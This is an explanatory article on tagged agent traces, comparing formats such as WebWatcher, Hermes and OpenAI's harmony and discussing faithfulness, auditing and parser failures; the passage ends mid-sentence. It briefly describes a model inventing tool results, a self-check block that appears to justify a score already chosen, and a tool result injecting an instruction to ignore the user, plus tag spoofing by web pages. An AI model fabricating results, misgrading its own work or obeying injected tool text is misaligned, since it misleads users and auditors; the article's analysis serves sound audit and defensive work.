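# Tagged Agent Traces: Marking Reasoning, Plans, Tool Calls and Results for Training and Audit

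## What is a tagged agent trace?

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it act, for instance by searching the web, running a program or querying a database. Each run produces an ordered record of the user's request, the text the model wrote, the tools it called, the results they returned and the final answer. This record is called an agent trace, or sometimes a transcript or trajectory. In a tagged trace, named markers divide the record into segments so that a program or a person can tell reasoning, commands and results apart. The markers usually follow the style of XML, a standard notation for labelled text, in which an opening tag such as `<plan>` and a closing tag, `</plan>`, enclose the text they label.

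Developers use these tags so that the software around the model can find the commands it must carry out. They also train models on tagged traces and read the traces after a failure. Some hope that requiring an agent to write its reasoning in a marked place will reduce its mistakes and let people see why it acted as it did.

### From tokens to an agent

A language model works on tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Repeated a few hundred times, this yields a paragraph. A thought, a command and an answer all come out of the same procedure, one token after another, and so do any tags that the model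 puts around them. (Some formats use special tokens, markers with their own entry in the vocabulary.)

A model can look things up only through a runtime, also called a harness or scaffold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime first assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the runtime runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a message with no further call, which can take hundreds of calls for one request.

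Codex makes each of these queries self-contained, so the prompt must include anything the model should take into account from earlier steps. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last, until the text grows too long and Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Most of the trace is therefore both a log for later readers and the model's input at the next step, and an error in an early segment stays in that input for the rest of the run.

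The loop is simple to implement. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a harness for base models, which have learnt to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. The prompt starts with a short sample that demonstrates the pattern. The model continues the text with some thinking and a command, then the harness runs the command and adds the output between observation tags. The model and the harness keep taking turns to extend the same document. The harness also has to catch a few structural failures, such as the model repeating the same action.

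### One trace in full

Suppose a user asks whether Oslo or Lisbon was warmer yesterday, and the agent has one tool, a weather look-up. This is an invented trace of the run, with each tag's name on the left.

| Tag | Text inside | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| request | Which was warmer yesterday, Oslo or Lisbon? | The user; the runtime places it in the prompt |
| think | I need yesterday's temperature for both cities. | The model |
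| plan | 1. Look up Oslo. 2. Look up Lisbon. 3. Compare. | The model |
| tool_call | weather_lookup, city: Oslo, day: yesterday | The model |
| tool_response | 4°C | The runtime, from the tool's output |
| think | Oslo was at 4°C. Lisbon is next. | The model |
| tool_call | weather_lookup, city: Lisbon, day: yesterday | The model |
| tool_response | 17°C | The runtime, from the tool's output |
| think | 17 − 4 = 13, so Lisbon was warmer. | The model |
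| answer | Lisbon, by 13 degrees. | The model |

Each cycle runs from a reasoning block through a tool call to an observation, which is the tool output that the runtime inserts. The trace has two of these cycles and then a closing step. The model stops generating text at the end of each tool call, and the runtime takes over. If the runtime let the model continue, the model could well produce a plausible temperature itself and put the right tags around it. The 4°C is an observation because the runtime inserted it, and the tag records this reliably only if the software works correctly.

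Published formats look much like the example. *WebWatcher* (Geng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the think, tool_call, tool_response and answer tags for an agent that researches questions about images, and *ParaAgent* (2026) also has a plan tag. In a nearly identical example from *XML Prompting as Grammar-Constrained Interaction* (2025), an assistant planning a picnic in Berlin looks up the forecast, records the reply of 22°C and sunshine in a separate segment, and then recommends the picnic. The paper gives transparency as its reason for keeping both the call and the reply. Not every system gives the plan a tag. Codex has a tool for updating the plan, so the plan appears as a tool call.

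The last reasoning block of the example shows the difference between a marker, the text it marks, and the computation that produced the text. The marker is the think tag, which classifies the segment as reasoning. The text is the subtraction inside it. The computation is whatever took place in the network as it produced the words "Lisbon" and "13". The text may describe that computation, but the trace isn't enough to tell. Lisbon is nearly always warmer than Oslo, so the model may have given "Lisbon" a high probability from the first line onward, before either look-up, and the trace would read exactly the same. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what determined the action, and a tag has no bearing on it.

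### The trajectory as a sequence of triples

For analysis it helps to have a definition that does not depend on any one format. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, define a trajectory as a sequence of triples:

T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)]

Here tᵢ is the thought, a piece of reasoning in natural language; aᵢ is the action, a call to an outside operation such as a compiler; and rᵢ is the action's result, such as the compiler's error message. The weather trace has two triples (n = 2). The first has the opening reasoning and plan as its thought, the Oslo look-up as its action and 4°C as its result. The second has the short note about Oslo, the Lisbon look-up and 17°C.

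The final reasoning and the answer fit this scheme poorly, since no result follows them. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the last step separately, as the one that contains the final answer. It also splits the action into the choice of tool and the arguments passed to it, which is useful because an agent can get one right and the other wrong, for example by calling the weather tool for the wrong day. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a proposal for a database of traces, defines a trace more loosely, as all requests, messages and tool executions in a task. The definition has to allow for agents that start subagents or fork, which makes the record a tree instead of a single sequence.

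Real logs rarely come as triples. Bouzenia and Pradel collected 120 trajectories, with a total of 2,822 iterations, from three agents that repair software. Two of the agents, RepairAgent and OpenHands, kept reasoning, actions and results in separate fields, though each needed its own parser. For AutoCodeRover, the researchers had to write a heuristic that searched the output for tool names and took the text before each name as the thought. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) converts the varied logs from different benchmarks to a simpler format, an ordered list in which each item has a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and some content. In converted data like this, a "thought" may be only the text that came before a tool call.

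### From worked examples to tags

Prompting models to write out their reasoning became common before there were tags for it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, intermediate steps and an answer. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the example shows the sum of five and six before the answer, eleven. The largest models scored more than twice as high on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with these examples as with examples that gave only answers. Only the phrase "The answer is" separated the reasoning from the answer.

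In two of that paper's control experiments, accuracy stayed at about the level of the bare-answer prompts. In one, the prompt led the model to write a row of dots instead of reasoning, and in the other, the reasoning came after the answer. Together, the results suggest that the content of the steps helped, provided it came before the answer. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but added that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

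These models reasoned without acting. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined reasoning with acting, and today's agent cycle descends from its format. An agent is usually described as picking an action from a set A. *ReAct* enlarged that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from L is a thought. It doesn't change the outside world or return an observation; it only joins the context that the model reads at the next step. Yao and colleagues wrote a few sample trajectories by hand, with plain labels for thoughts, actions and observations, and a model imitated them without further training. For factual questions, the model had three actions: search Wikipedia for an entity, look up a string on the page, and finish with an answer. Plans had no label of their own and appeared among the thoughts.

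The next step in this history involves training, and explaining it requires two terms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate finished examples by making each token in them more probable. A person or another model must first produce good examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable, so nobody has to supply the correct steps.

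*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made think tags widely familiar. The company trained a base model with reinforcement learning alone to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A fixed template told the model to put its reasoning between think tags and its answer between answer tags. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following the format, and neither part restricted what the reasoning could contain. During training, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The template stayed the same throughout, so the rise doesn't measure what the tags contributed.

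R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the finished DeepSeek-R1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes four stages: fine-tuning on selected examples of long reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, fine-tuning on the best of the model's own outputs together with other material, and reinforcement learning on tasks of all kinds. The template had no place for tools. Agents such as WebWatcher put ReAct's cycle inside similar tags. Geng and colleagues trained WebWatcher in the same order, fine-tuning it on complete tool-use trajectories before applying reinforcement learning.

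### Three claims for tagging

People who recommend tagged traces tend to say that software can parse them, agents perform better with them, and humans can audit them. These claims are separate, and each needs its own evidence.

The easiest property to test is whether software can parse the output, because one can count how often a program fails to recover the segments. The result depends on the format. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* compared pure JSON (a common data format), pure XML and pure Markdown (a light notation for formatted text) with a mixture that used Markdown for the thinking and XML tags for commands and results. The mixture gave the most stable runs. Parsing does fail in practice. Bouzenia and Pradel had to exclude 8.3% of the actions in their sample, including some that AutoCodeRover itself had failed to parse. A trace can also parse perfectly even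 if every decision in it is bad.

The classic evidence for the claim that agents perform better is a comparison by Yao and colleagues, who deleted the thoughts from their sample trajectories and prompted the same model with what remained. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, the best prompt with thoughts succeeded in 71% of games and the best without them in 45%. The gap was much smaller on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Prompts with thoughts scored 27.4% there and prompts without them 25.7%, while plain chain-of-thought prompting without tools scored 29.4%. The explanation of the ALFWorld gain is also disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance there to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, not to the interleaving of thoughts with actions,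 and reports that changes as slight as synonyms in the examples could disrupt the method. Even if Yao and colleagues are right, their experiment removed the thoughts together with their labels, so it tests whether writing reasoning helps but cannot isolate the effect of marking it.

Papers often give easier auditing as a reason for a design without measuring it. *DeepSeek-R1* justifies its format reward partly by saying that delimited reasoning is more interpretable and easier to analyse, and Yao and colleagues say that people can inspect the thoughts to see why a decision was made. The claim has some merit. Kim and colleagues point out that two agents can reach the same answer, one directly and the other through redundant calls and invented facts, and that only the trace shows the difference. Bouzenia and Pradel found that thoughts and actions seldom disagreed, but that runs where they did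 were more likely to fail or to cost more, so an auditor can treat disagreement as a warning sign without knowing what causes the correlation.

An audit can verify some segments of a trace more fully than others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. If an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, for example, someone has to check the airline's database to see whether the booking exists. In the weather trace, an auditor with access to the tool's own logs can confirm that the service returned 4°C and 17°C, that both calls asked about the right day, and that the difference is 13, but cannot confirm from the trace that the model answered "Lisbon" because of the subtraction.

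## How do trace formats keep reasoning, plans, tool calls and tool results apart?

When the agent in the weather example asks for Oslo's temperature, the runtime has to recognise the request, extract the tool's name and arguments, and return the temperature where the model will read it as a result. A trace format is the set of conventions that lets the runtime do this. The simplest formats put tags in ordinary text. Others put the same tags inside messages that already have a role, such as user or tool. OpenAI's harmony format drops the tags and gives every message a header. The agent does the same things in each format, but the trace of the weather run looks different.

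### Tags in ordinary text

WebWatcher, the agent that researches questions about images, has one of the simplest formats. Geng and colleagues tag each part of the ReAct cycle. Thoughts go in `think`, and observations go in `tool_response`. An action goes in `tool_call` if it uses a tool and in `answer` if it ends the run. Plans have no tag of their own because the paper defines a thought as "intermediate reasoning or plan". The weather agent would therefore write its three steps in the first `think` block.

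The runtime acts on the tool_call block and has no use for the think block. The paper's formal definition of a trajectory has no place for thoughts either:

τ = {(t₀, o₀), (t₁, o₁), …, (t_L, o_L)}

Here tᵢ is a tool-use action, not a thought, and oᵢ is the observation that follows it. Bouzenia and Pradel's triples keep the thought as a separate item, which suits people who study agents, but action-observation pairs are enough to run an agent.

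### Tags inside messages

Chat models take their input as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user, assistant or tool. A chat template turns this list into a single sequence of tokens, with a marker at the start of each message. A trace format for chat models can therefore mark a segment twice, with a tag and with the role of the message that contains it.

Nous Research's *Trajectory Format* describes how the company's agent software, Hermes Agent, uses role labels and tags to separate the parts of a saved run. Each message has a "from" field, which is set to system, human, gpt or tool, and a "value" field, which contains the text. Within the text, think tags mark reasoning, tool_call tags mark tool calls, and tool_response tags mark tool results. The role names follow the ShareGPT convention, in which "gpt" means the model, whoever made it, so the documentation's example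 uses that label for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The table below shows the first look-up and the end of the weather run in both formats. It leaves out the Lisbon look-up, which follows the same pattern. Geng and colleagues require tool calls to conform to a schema, which is assumed here to be a JSON schema.

| Segment | WebWatcher | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and plan | think: I need yesterday's temperature for both cities. Oslo first, then Lisbon, then compare. | The same think block, in a message from "gpt" |
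| Call | tool_call: {"name": "weather_lookup", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo", "day": "yesterday"}} | The same tool_call block, in the same message |
| Result | tool_response: 4°C | tool_response: {"tool_call_id": "call_1", "name": "weather_lookup", "content": "4°C"}, in a message from "tool" |
| Last reasoning | think: 17 − 4 = 13, so Lisbon was warmer. | The same think block, in a new message from "gpt" |
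| Answer | answer: Lisbon, by 13 degrees. | The same sentence without a tag, after the think block |

The double marking lets a reader check the tag against the message's sender. If the model made up a temperature and wrapped it in tool_response tags, the text would be in a message from "gpt", where no tool result belongs. In WebWatcher's format, the made-up result would look like a real one.

Each Hermes result also includes an identifier for the call it answers, but the saved calls have no identifiers, so results can't be matched to calls that way. This matters when an agent makes several calls at once, because Hermes writes them as separate tool_call blocks in one message and puts all the results in the next. If the weather agent had asked about both cities together, both results would have the name weather_lookup, and only their order would show which temperature belonged to Oslo.

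### A header for every message

OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, on the harmony format and warns that they will not work correctly without it. A run in harmony is a sequence of messages. Each one opens with a special token, then comes a header, another special token, the content and a closing token. The header can have up to four fields:

- The **author** has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. For a tool result, the name of the particular tool replaces the word "tool".
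- The **channel** sorts the model's output by purpose. The model has to choose one for every message it writes.
- The **recipient**, written as "to=" and a name, addresses a call to a tool or a result to the assistant.
- The **content type** indicates how to read the content, for instance as JSON.

In harmony, the same parts of the weather run look like this:

| Segment | Author | Channel | Recipient | Type | Content | Closing token |
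|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | user | – | – | – | Which was warmer yesterday, Oslo or Lisbon? | end |
| Reasoning | assistant | analysis | – | – | I need yesterday's temperature for both cities. | end |
| Call | assistant | commentary | functions.weather_lookup | json | {"city": "Oslo", "day": "yesterday"} | call |
| Result | functions.weather_lookup | commentary | assistant | – | {"temperature": 4} | end |
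| Last reasoning | assistant | analysis | – | – | 17 − 4 = 13, so Lisbon was warmer. | end |
| Answer | assistant | final | – | – | Lisbon, by 13 degrees. | return |

The tool's name is now in the header instead of the JSON, so the content holds only the arguments. After the closing token "end", the model may continue with another message, as it does between its reasoning and its call. The runtime stops sampling at the other two closing tokens, at "call" because a tool has to run and at "return" because the answer is complete.

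The analysis channel is for the model's chain of thought. OpenAI advises developers not to show this text to users, because the company did not train the model to meet the same safety standards there as in the final answer. The final channel is for the answer. The commentary channel is for calls to functions, the tools a developer defines, and OpenAI tells developers to add a line to the system message that sends function calls to this channel.

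In harmony, tool calls can appear in both the analysis and commentary channels. OpenAI trained the models to use two built-in tools, a web browser and a Python interpreter, which they normally call from the analysis channel and occasionally from commentary. If the weather agent ran Python to subtract 4 from 17, the call would appear among its reasoning, with "python" as the recipient. Before a series of calls, the model sometimes also writes a preamble for the user in the commentary channel, such as a numbered action plan. Anyone who wants a list of an agent's actions should therefore select messages by recipient, because a search of the commentary channel would pick up plans and miss most of the browsing.

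When instructions conflict, OpenAI also ranks the roles from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. If the weather service returned a sentence telling the agent to ignore the user, the header would mark that sentence as coming from a tool, the lowest-ranking source. Whether the model then disregards it depends on its training.

The content type also doesn't guarantee the format of the output. The special token that introduces it is named "constrain", but it only marks the intended format. In a related passage on structured answers, OpenAI points out that a schema in the prompt influences the model without guaranteeing the result. Developers who need a guarantee have to enforce a grammar while the model generates.

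### Ordinary characters or special tokens

A plain-text tag is a short run of ordinary tokens, which can also appear in any other text. Harmony marks its boundaries with seven special tokens, each with its own number in the vocabulary. For example, 200006 opens a message. The labels between the boundaries are ordinary words. In a sample sequence from OpenAI, the channel marker (200005) is followed by the word "analysis" (35644) and then the marker that starts the content (200008). A user who types "analysis" may also produce 35644, but if the software encodes user text correctly, that text never contains 200005, so nothing marks the word as a channel name.

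Plain-text tags lack this protection. If a web page happens to contain a closing tool_response tag, the model receives the same characters that the runtime would have written. But plain-text tags take almost no work to introduce. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) defines a search tag for queries and an information tag for results in a prompt, and supports models as different as Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Special tokens, by contrast, mean nothing to a model until it has been trained on them, so a format that uses them is tied to the models that have had that training.

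Developers can give an entire opening think tag its own entry in the vocabulary, and it will print exactly like a tag made of ordinary characters. One has to check the vocabulary to tell which kind a marker is.

### Arguments and results

JSON gives every argument a name. *A²FM* (2025), from OPPO's AI agent team, describes a model whose page-reading tool takes a web address and a question about the page, and the names keep the runtime from confusing the two. The alternative is to name the tag after the tool and put the argument inside as bare text. *Chain-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that plays several cooperating agents. To search the web, the model writes a query between web_search tags.

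Bare text is easier to read but has no obvious place for a second argument. In one published trace, an agent looks for the architects of a landmark in Chicago. In its reasoning, it notes that the search tool takes both a query and a number of results, and it chooses ten results "for sufficient coverage". The web_search block that follows contains only the query, most likely because the format had nowhere to write the number, and the search returns five results.

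Programs are also awkward to write in JSON, because every line break and quotation mark needs an escape character. In *Beacon*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images by writing Python code that crops, rotates or measures them. The model puts the code directly between tool_call tags, and the last line must be an expression that returns an image or a number. *A²FM* instead passes code as a JSON argument, so all three of its tools use the same format.

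The model has to stop after a tool call, whatever form the call takes. Harmony uses the "call" token for this. With plain-text tags, the runtime must watch for the closing tool_call tag and cut the output off there. The prompt for Beacon also tells the model that the system inserts the tool_response block and that the model must never write one itself. This instruction makes an invented result less likely, while stopping the output after the call prevents the model from continuing into one.

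### Fixed and free order

Some formats prescribe the order of segments as well as their names. *GUI-Rise* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that operates websites and phone apps from screenshots. At each step, the agent must write an estimate of its progress, the reasoning for its decision, the action, and a summary of the run so far, in that order. A simple function returns 1 if all four tagged components appear in order and 0 otherwise, which makes the format easy to reward in training. The action is a dictionary with exactly three entries: the type of action, a value such as a button's label, and a position on the screen.

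The summary also becomes part of the model's input at the next step, along with the instruction and the new screenshot, but the model doesn't see its earlier reasoning. In an example that Liu and colleagues include in a prompt for generating training data, the user wants to see September events in New York. The agent has chosen the city and the dates, but the page still lists events in March, so it decides to click "Apply". The summary records that the user "applied the filters", but the agent writes it in the same output as the action, before the click happens. If the click misses, the summary is false, and only the next screenshot can reveal the error to the model.

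In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li and colleagues argue against a fixed sequence. Their diagram contrasts the rigid cycle of thinking, acting and observing with their own design, in which the model can revise its plan, reflect or verify at any point. *A²FM* falls between the two, with a plan only at the first step and a summary every few steps, once there are enough actions to summarise. A fixed order lets a program find a missing segment by position, but the model has to fill every slot even when it has nothing new to add. When the order is free, a reader can infer very little from the absence of a reflection.

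### Plans that later actions can be compared with

WebWatcher's think block can hold a plan, but a separate plan tag makes it easier for a reader to check what the agent did against what it intended. Reasoning can raise an idea and drop it, so if the weather agent's reasoning mentions that humidity might matter and no humidity look-up follows, nothing has gone wrong. A plan block lists what the agent intends to do before it does any of it. If the plan has look-ups for Oslo and Lisbon, a reader can easily spot an extra call for Madrid or a missing call for either planned city.

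This works better when the plan is specific, since a plan like "Find the relevant information" would fit nearly any sequence of calls. *A²FM* prompts the agent to set one to five goals that it can pursue in parallel. Each goal has one to five paths, which the agent tries in turn if earlier ones fail, and each path has a criterion for success. Later summary blocks mark each goal as completed, in progress or blocked, and record which paths worked and which to try next. Ordinary reasoning in this mode is untagged text between the tagged segments, so a program can find the plan more easily than the reasoning around it.

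*A²FM* includes a trace in which the user asks how many more layers the encoder of BERT Base has than the encoder of the original Transformer. The plan's three goals are to find the number for BERT, find the number for the Transformer, and subtract. For each model, the preferred path is to search for the original paper and extract the number from it. A reader can check the calls against this plan. The agent first searches for both papers in parallel, then opens them and finds 12 layers for BERT and 6 for the Transformer. Up to this point, it doesn't need the fallback paths, such as looking at model cards. The third goal requires at least two independent sources per model. The tool responses contain these, since a blog article in the search results also gives 12 for BERT and several other pages give 6 for the Transformer.

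The reader compares text the model wrote early on with the calls the runtime carried out and the results it inserted. A summary block is weaker evidence than those calls and results because the model writes it too. If the summary marks a goal as completed, the reader still has to find the tool response that supports this.

An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan. In the *Chain-of-Agents* trace about the Chicago landmark, the plan assumes that the building has the same namesake as a city in a NASA photograph, which turns out to be Marquette, Michigan. Partway through its reasoning, the agent questions whether such a building exists and considers changing the plan, but then it finds the Marquette Building. If the search had failed, a good agent would have departed from the plan. Even when the actions match the plan, the model may not have used it, because the same steps may have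 been obvious without it.

### Reflection, verification and their contents

*Chain-of-Agents* has the most tags of the formats here. Its diagram of a training example uses six main ones: think, plan, tools, observation, reflection and answer. The tools tag encloses another tag for the particular tool, such as web_search or crawl_page. The full traces in the paper's appendix omit the tools tag and add suggested_answer and double_check. The format has so many tags because Li and colleagues made the training data by converting runs of OAgents, a system in which several agents divide the work. In the trained model, the "planning agent" and the "verification agent" are the same network writing under different tags, so a double_check block is the model's grade for its own answer rather than an independent assessment.

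The same tag can also hold different kinds of text. In the diagram, a reflection block contains prose about the need to revise the plan. In the appendix traces, it contains three short ratings, for conflicts in the information, the effectiveness of the tools and the progress of the run, while the prose behind the ratings is in the think block before it. When the agent doubts whether the Chicago landmark exists, it mentions a "potential flaw" in its think block and suggests that the plan needs modification, but then rates all three items "Good" in the reflection block. Someone who extracted only the reflection blocks would miss the doubt.

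In that trace, the model's reasoning also mentions a score before the double_check block gives it. The user asked for the name of an architectural firm, but the reasoning just before the block begins with the claim that the user wants to know "why the suggested answer received a score of 4". The block then gives a score of 4. One plausible explanation is that the training data contained justifications written for grades that already existed. So although the tags place the reasoning before the verdict, the text suggests that the model did not weigh the answer before settling on a grade.

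### Two meanings of "observation"

Research on agents usually reserves the word "observation" for what the environment returns, and *Chain-of-Agents* uses its observation tag in that sense. Beacon's observation tag instead encloses the model's description and interpretation of the code's output, which the model has to write after the runtime inserts that output in a tool_response block. Wang and colleagues use the word both ways in consecutive sentences, saying first that the output returns "as an observation" in tool_response tags and then that the model generates an observation about it.

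The names vary enough across formats that a reader can't rely on them:

| Format | Reasoning | Plan | Tool result | Other segments by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebWatcher | think | inside think | tool_response | answer |
| Hermes | think | no tag | tool_response | untagged answer |
| harmony | analysis channel | no tag; sometimes a preamble | message with the tool as author | final channel |
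| *A²FM*, when using tools | untagged | plan | tool_response | summary, answer |
| *Chain-of-Agents* | think | plan | observation | reflection, suggested_answer, double_check, answer |
| GUI-Rise | progress estimation, decision reasoning | no tag | new screenshot, as input | summary |
| Beacon | untagged | no tag | tool_response | observation, answer |

Wang and colleagues added the extra segment because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they used to generate training trajectories, sometimes ran code and moved on without comment. This left it unclear how the output supported the answer. In a repair step, the same model adds missing observations and corrects vague ones. The repair leaves the tool responses unchanged, but some observations in the training data were added later.

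An example from the prompt shows how much interpretation an observation can contain. The question is whether a man's phone is both blue and closed. The model writes code that draws a box around the phone, and the runtime returns the image with the box on it. In the observation, the model then states that the phone is visibly blue and can't be closed because the man is holding it to his ear. Both statements may be right, but the code only drew the box. The colour is the model's reading of the picture, and "not closed" is an inference from how people hold phones. In an earlier observation in the same example, after a call that returned the size of the image, the model explains why the size is useful but doesn't give it.

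Suppose the weather agent used Beacon's tags. The service returns 4°C, and the model writes "Oslo was at 14°C" as its observation. A reader who knows the tag's usual meaning would blame the weather service for the model's error. Software that merges traces from *Chain-of-Agents* and Beacon and sorts the segments by tag name can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Both need to check who wrote each segment, and in Beacon the tool's own output is in tool_response.

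### One tag for reasoning from different sources

Projects that collect traces from many models usually want them in one format. Nous Research documents how the Hermes converter does this. Some providers return the model's reasoning in a separate field, which the converter wraps in think tags and puts before the rest of the message. If a model's built-in reasoning is off, Hermes can ask for reasoning through the system prompt, and the model writes it between REASONING_SCRATCHPAD tags. The converter changes these to think tags as well, so the tags no longer show whether the reasoning was built-in or prompted.

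After the conversion, a reader can no longer tell whether a text came from a mode that the provider built into the model or from the model following an instruction in the prompt. The two kinds of text may differ in length, style and relation to the answer, and anyone who wants to compare them has to record the source elsewhere before the converter runs.

If the converter finds no reasoning in a message from the model, it inserts an empty think block so that every such message has one. According to the documentation, this keeps the training data consistent. An empty block in a Hermes trace therefore means that the converter had no text to put there. The model may not have written the block itself, and it may have produced reasoning that the provider did not pass on. Hermes's batch mode, which produces many traces, discards any run with no reasoning in any of its messages. It keeps runs with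 reasoning in only some messages, including their empty blocks.

The converter also rewrites tool calls and instructions. Calls sent to the provider in its own format appear in the saved trace as JSON between tool_call tags. When saving the trace, the converter replaces the conversation's system message with one generated from a template that explains the tags and lists the tools. In the documentation's example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears to follow an instruction to use tool_call tags, but the saved file would look the same if the model had received different instructions and had never produced a tag.

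## What goes wrong when software reads, stores or returns the tags badly?

Unlike the Hermes converter, which rewrites traces by design, other software damages them by accident, usually because two programs interpret a marker differently. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intent-execution gap" for mismatches between a model and its runtime. The runtime may do something the model did not intend, such as replacing every match in a file when only one should have changed, or the model may receive a misleading report of what the runtime did. Badly handled tags can cause both problems, and the resulting failure is easy to mistake for bad reasoning.

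### Calls that the parser rejects or misses

The parser is the part of the runtime that finds the segments in a model's output. Developers write it for a particular output format, and it can fail on a correct call in a different format. Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action in Arabic*, trained FunctionGemma, a small Google model for tool calls, on Arabic requests. Before training, more than 87% of its outputs on 2,873 test requests contained no valid call. After training, that share fell below 1%.

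Nacar and colleagues then trained a second version to write a think block before each call. Strict validators marked many of its outputs as parse failures, even though they followed the trained format, because the think tags came before the marker that opens a call. When the check allowed for reasoning, the model named the right function in 99.2% of 240 test cases. They don't say how many outputs the strict validators rejected. They also report no score for the first version on the same 240 cases, so it's unclear whether reasoning improved the calls.

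Parse failures also hide other errors. In the researchers' breakdown for the first version, parse failures fell from 80.7% to 0.76% with training, while calls to the wrong function rose from 3.3% to 23.6%. This rise probably occurred because most outputs before training had no readable function to judge, not because the model got worse at choosing functions.

A faulty check can do damage before training even begins. Some tools in the Arabic dataset had optional arguments with a fixed list of permitted values, E. The original check accepted an example only if the argument's value v was on the list:

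valid = (v ∈ E)

If an example left the argument out, v was None, and the check rejected a perfectly good example. The corrected rule is:

valid = (v = None) ∨ (v ∈ E)

This change restored thousands of examples and brought back six tools that had lost all of theirs.

Software usually handles unexpected reasoning by parsing in stages. *QMUL_AK at AISA-ArabicFC* (2026) describes a system that skips the optional reasoning, takes the first valid JSON object after it, and checks that object against the functions available for the request. If the model chose an unavailable function, the system records that no call took place. It also removes arguments that the function doesn't accept, but it never substitutes another function or makes up a value.

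The same system then replaces the model's reasoning with a fixed Arabic sentence that matches the chosen function. Every trace therefore has reasoning that agrees with the action. The paper acknowledges that its scores for this part measure whether a trace is present, not whether it is faithful. Anyone who later audits the stored traces would read reasoning that the model never wrote.

Streaming causes a different kind of parsing failure. Many runtimes process output in small pieces as the model produces it, and one piece can contain both the end of a reasoning block and the start of a tool call. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that existing open-source parsers, when used with the Laguna models, silently dropped the text after such a boundary. The result looked the same as if the model had misused its special tokens. Laguna's developers contributed corrected parsers to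 vLLM, a program for running models.

Laguna's chat template also writes the opening think tag at the end of the prompt, so the model's output has only the closing one. A parser that searches the output for a matching pair won't find one.

### When the template and the specification disagree

OpenAI's gpt-oss models had several such problems. On the Hugging Face page for gpt-oss-120b, a user compared the model's chat template with OpenAI's guide to the harmony format. The template treated any text before a tool call as private reasoning, so a preamble that the model had addressed to the user, such as "I will check that", would come back to the model under the analysis label. The template also wrote "json" without the special token that normally introduces it. OpenAI replied that developers have to add this token to the content type themselves, because calls to the built-in tools usually don't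 have it.

Another user reported that the template closed earlier answers with harmony's "end" token, although the guide showed "return". The template was right, and a developer who followed the guide exactly would have stored every answer incorrectly. The model generates "return" to stop, but software that saves the answer for later prompts should replace it with "end". A tool call keeps its "call" token.

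The discussion does not measure how much harm these mismatches do. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that badly formatted prompts at least make function calling worse, but it gives no figure either.

A tool call in the wrong channel can end a run early. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a thread on the forum of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, a developer describes an agent that searches a user manual. It handled short tasks well, but on questions that needed about five or more calls, it sometimes produced a call as raw text. The software treated that text as the final answer and stopped. The developer traced this to calls the model had put in the analysis channel instead of the commentary channel. Other users had the same problem but disagreed about whether the model or the software caused it.

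The developer's workaround was a second parser. When the normal parser finds no call, the second one searches the text for the pattern of a harmony call, extracts the function name and arguments, and logs a warning. This lets the run continue, but if the agent's answer quotes an example call from a manual, the second parser may execute it. Reading the recipient from the special tokens before they are converted to text would be safer, but a developer who gets only text from a hosting company can't do this.

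OpenAI provides a test that catches the more obvious errors. It sends tool-calling requests to a server and checks whether the model called the right tool and whether the responses have the right structure. A good server should produce no invalid requests and score above 90% on two measures: how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, and how often all of them do. OpenAI describes this as a smoke test and recommends running full benchmarks too. The manual-search agent failed only after several successful calls, so a test of short requests might well have missed its problem.

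### Reasoning that never returns to the model

A model can read its earlier reasoning only if the software includes it in the next prompt. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on the Chinese company MiniMax's models, expresses the choice in two formulas. Let Hₜ be the history before step t, rₜ the reasoning at that step, aₜ the tool call and oₜ the observation, with ⊕ for "followed by". Software that keeps the reasoning builds the next history like this:

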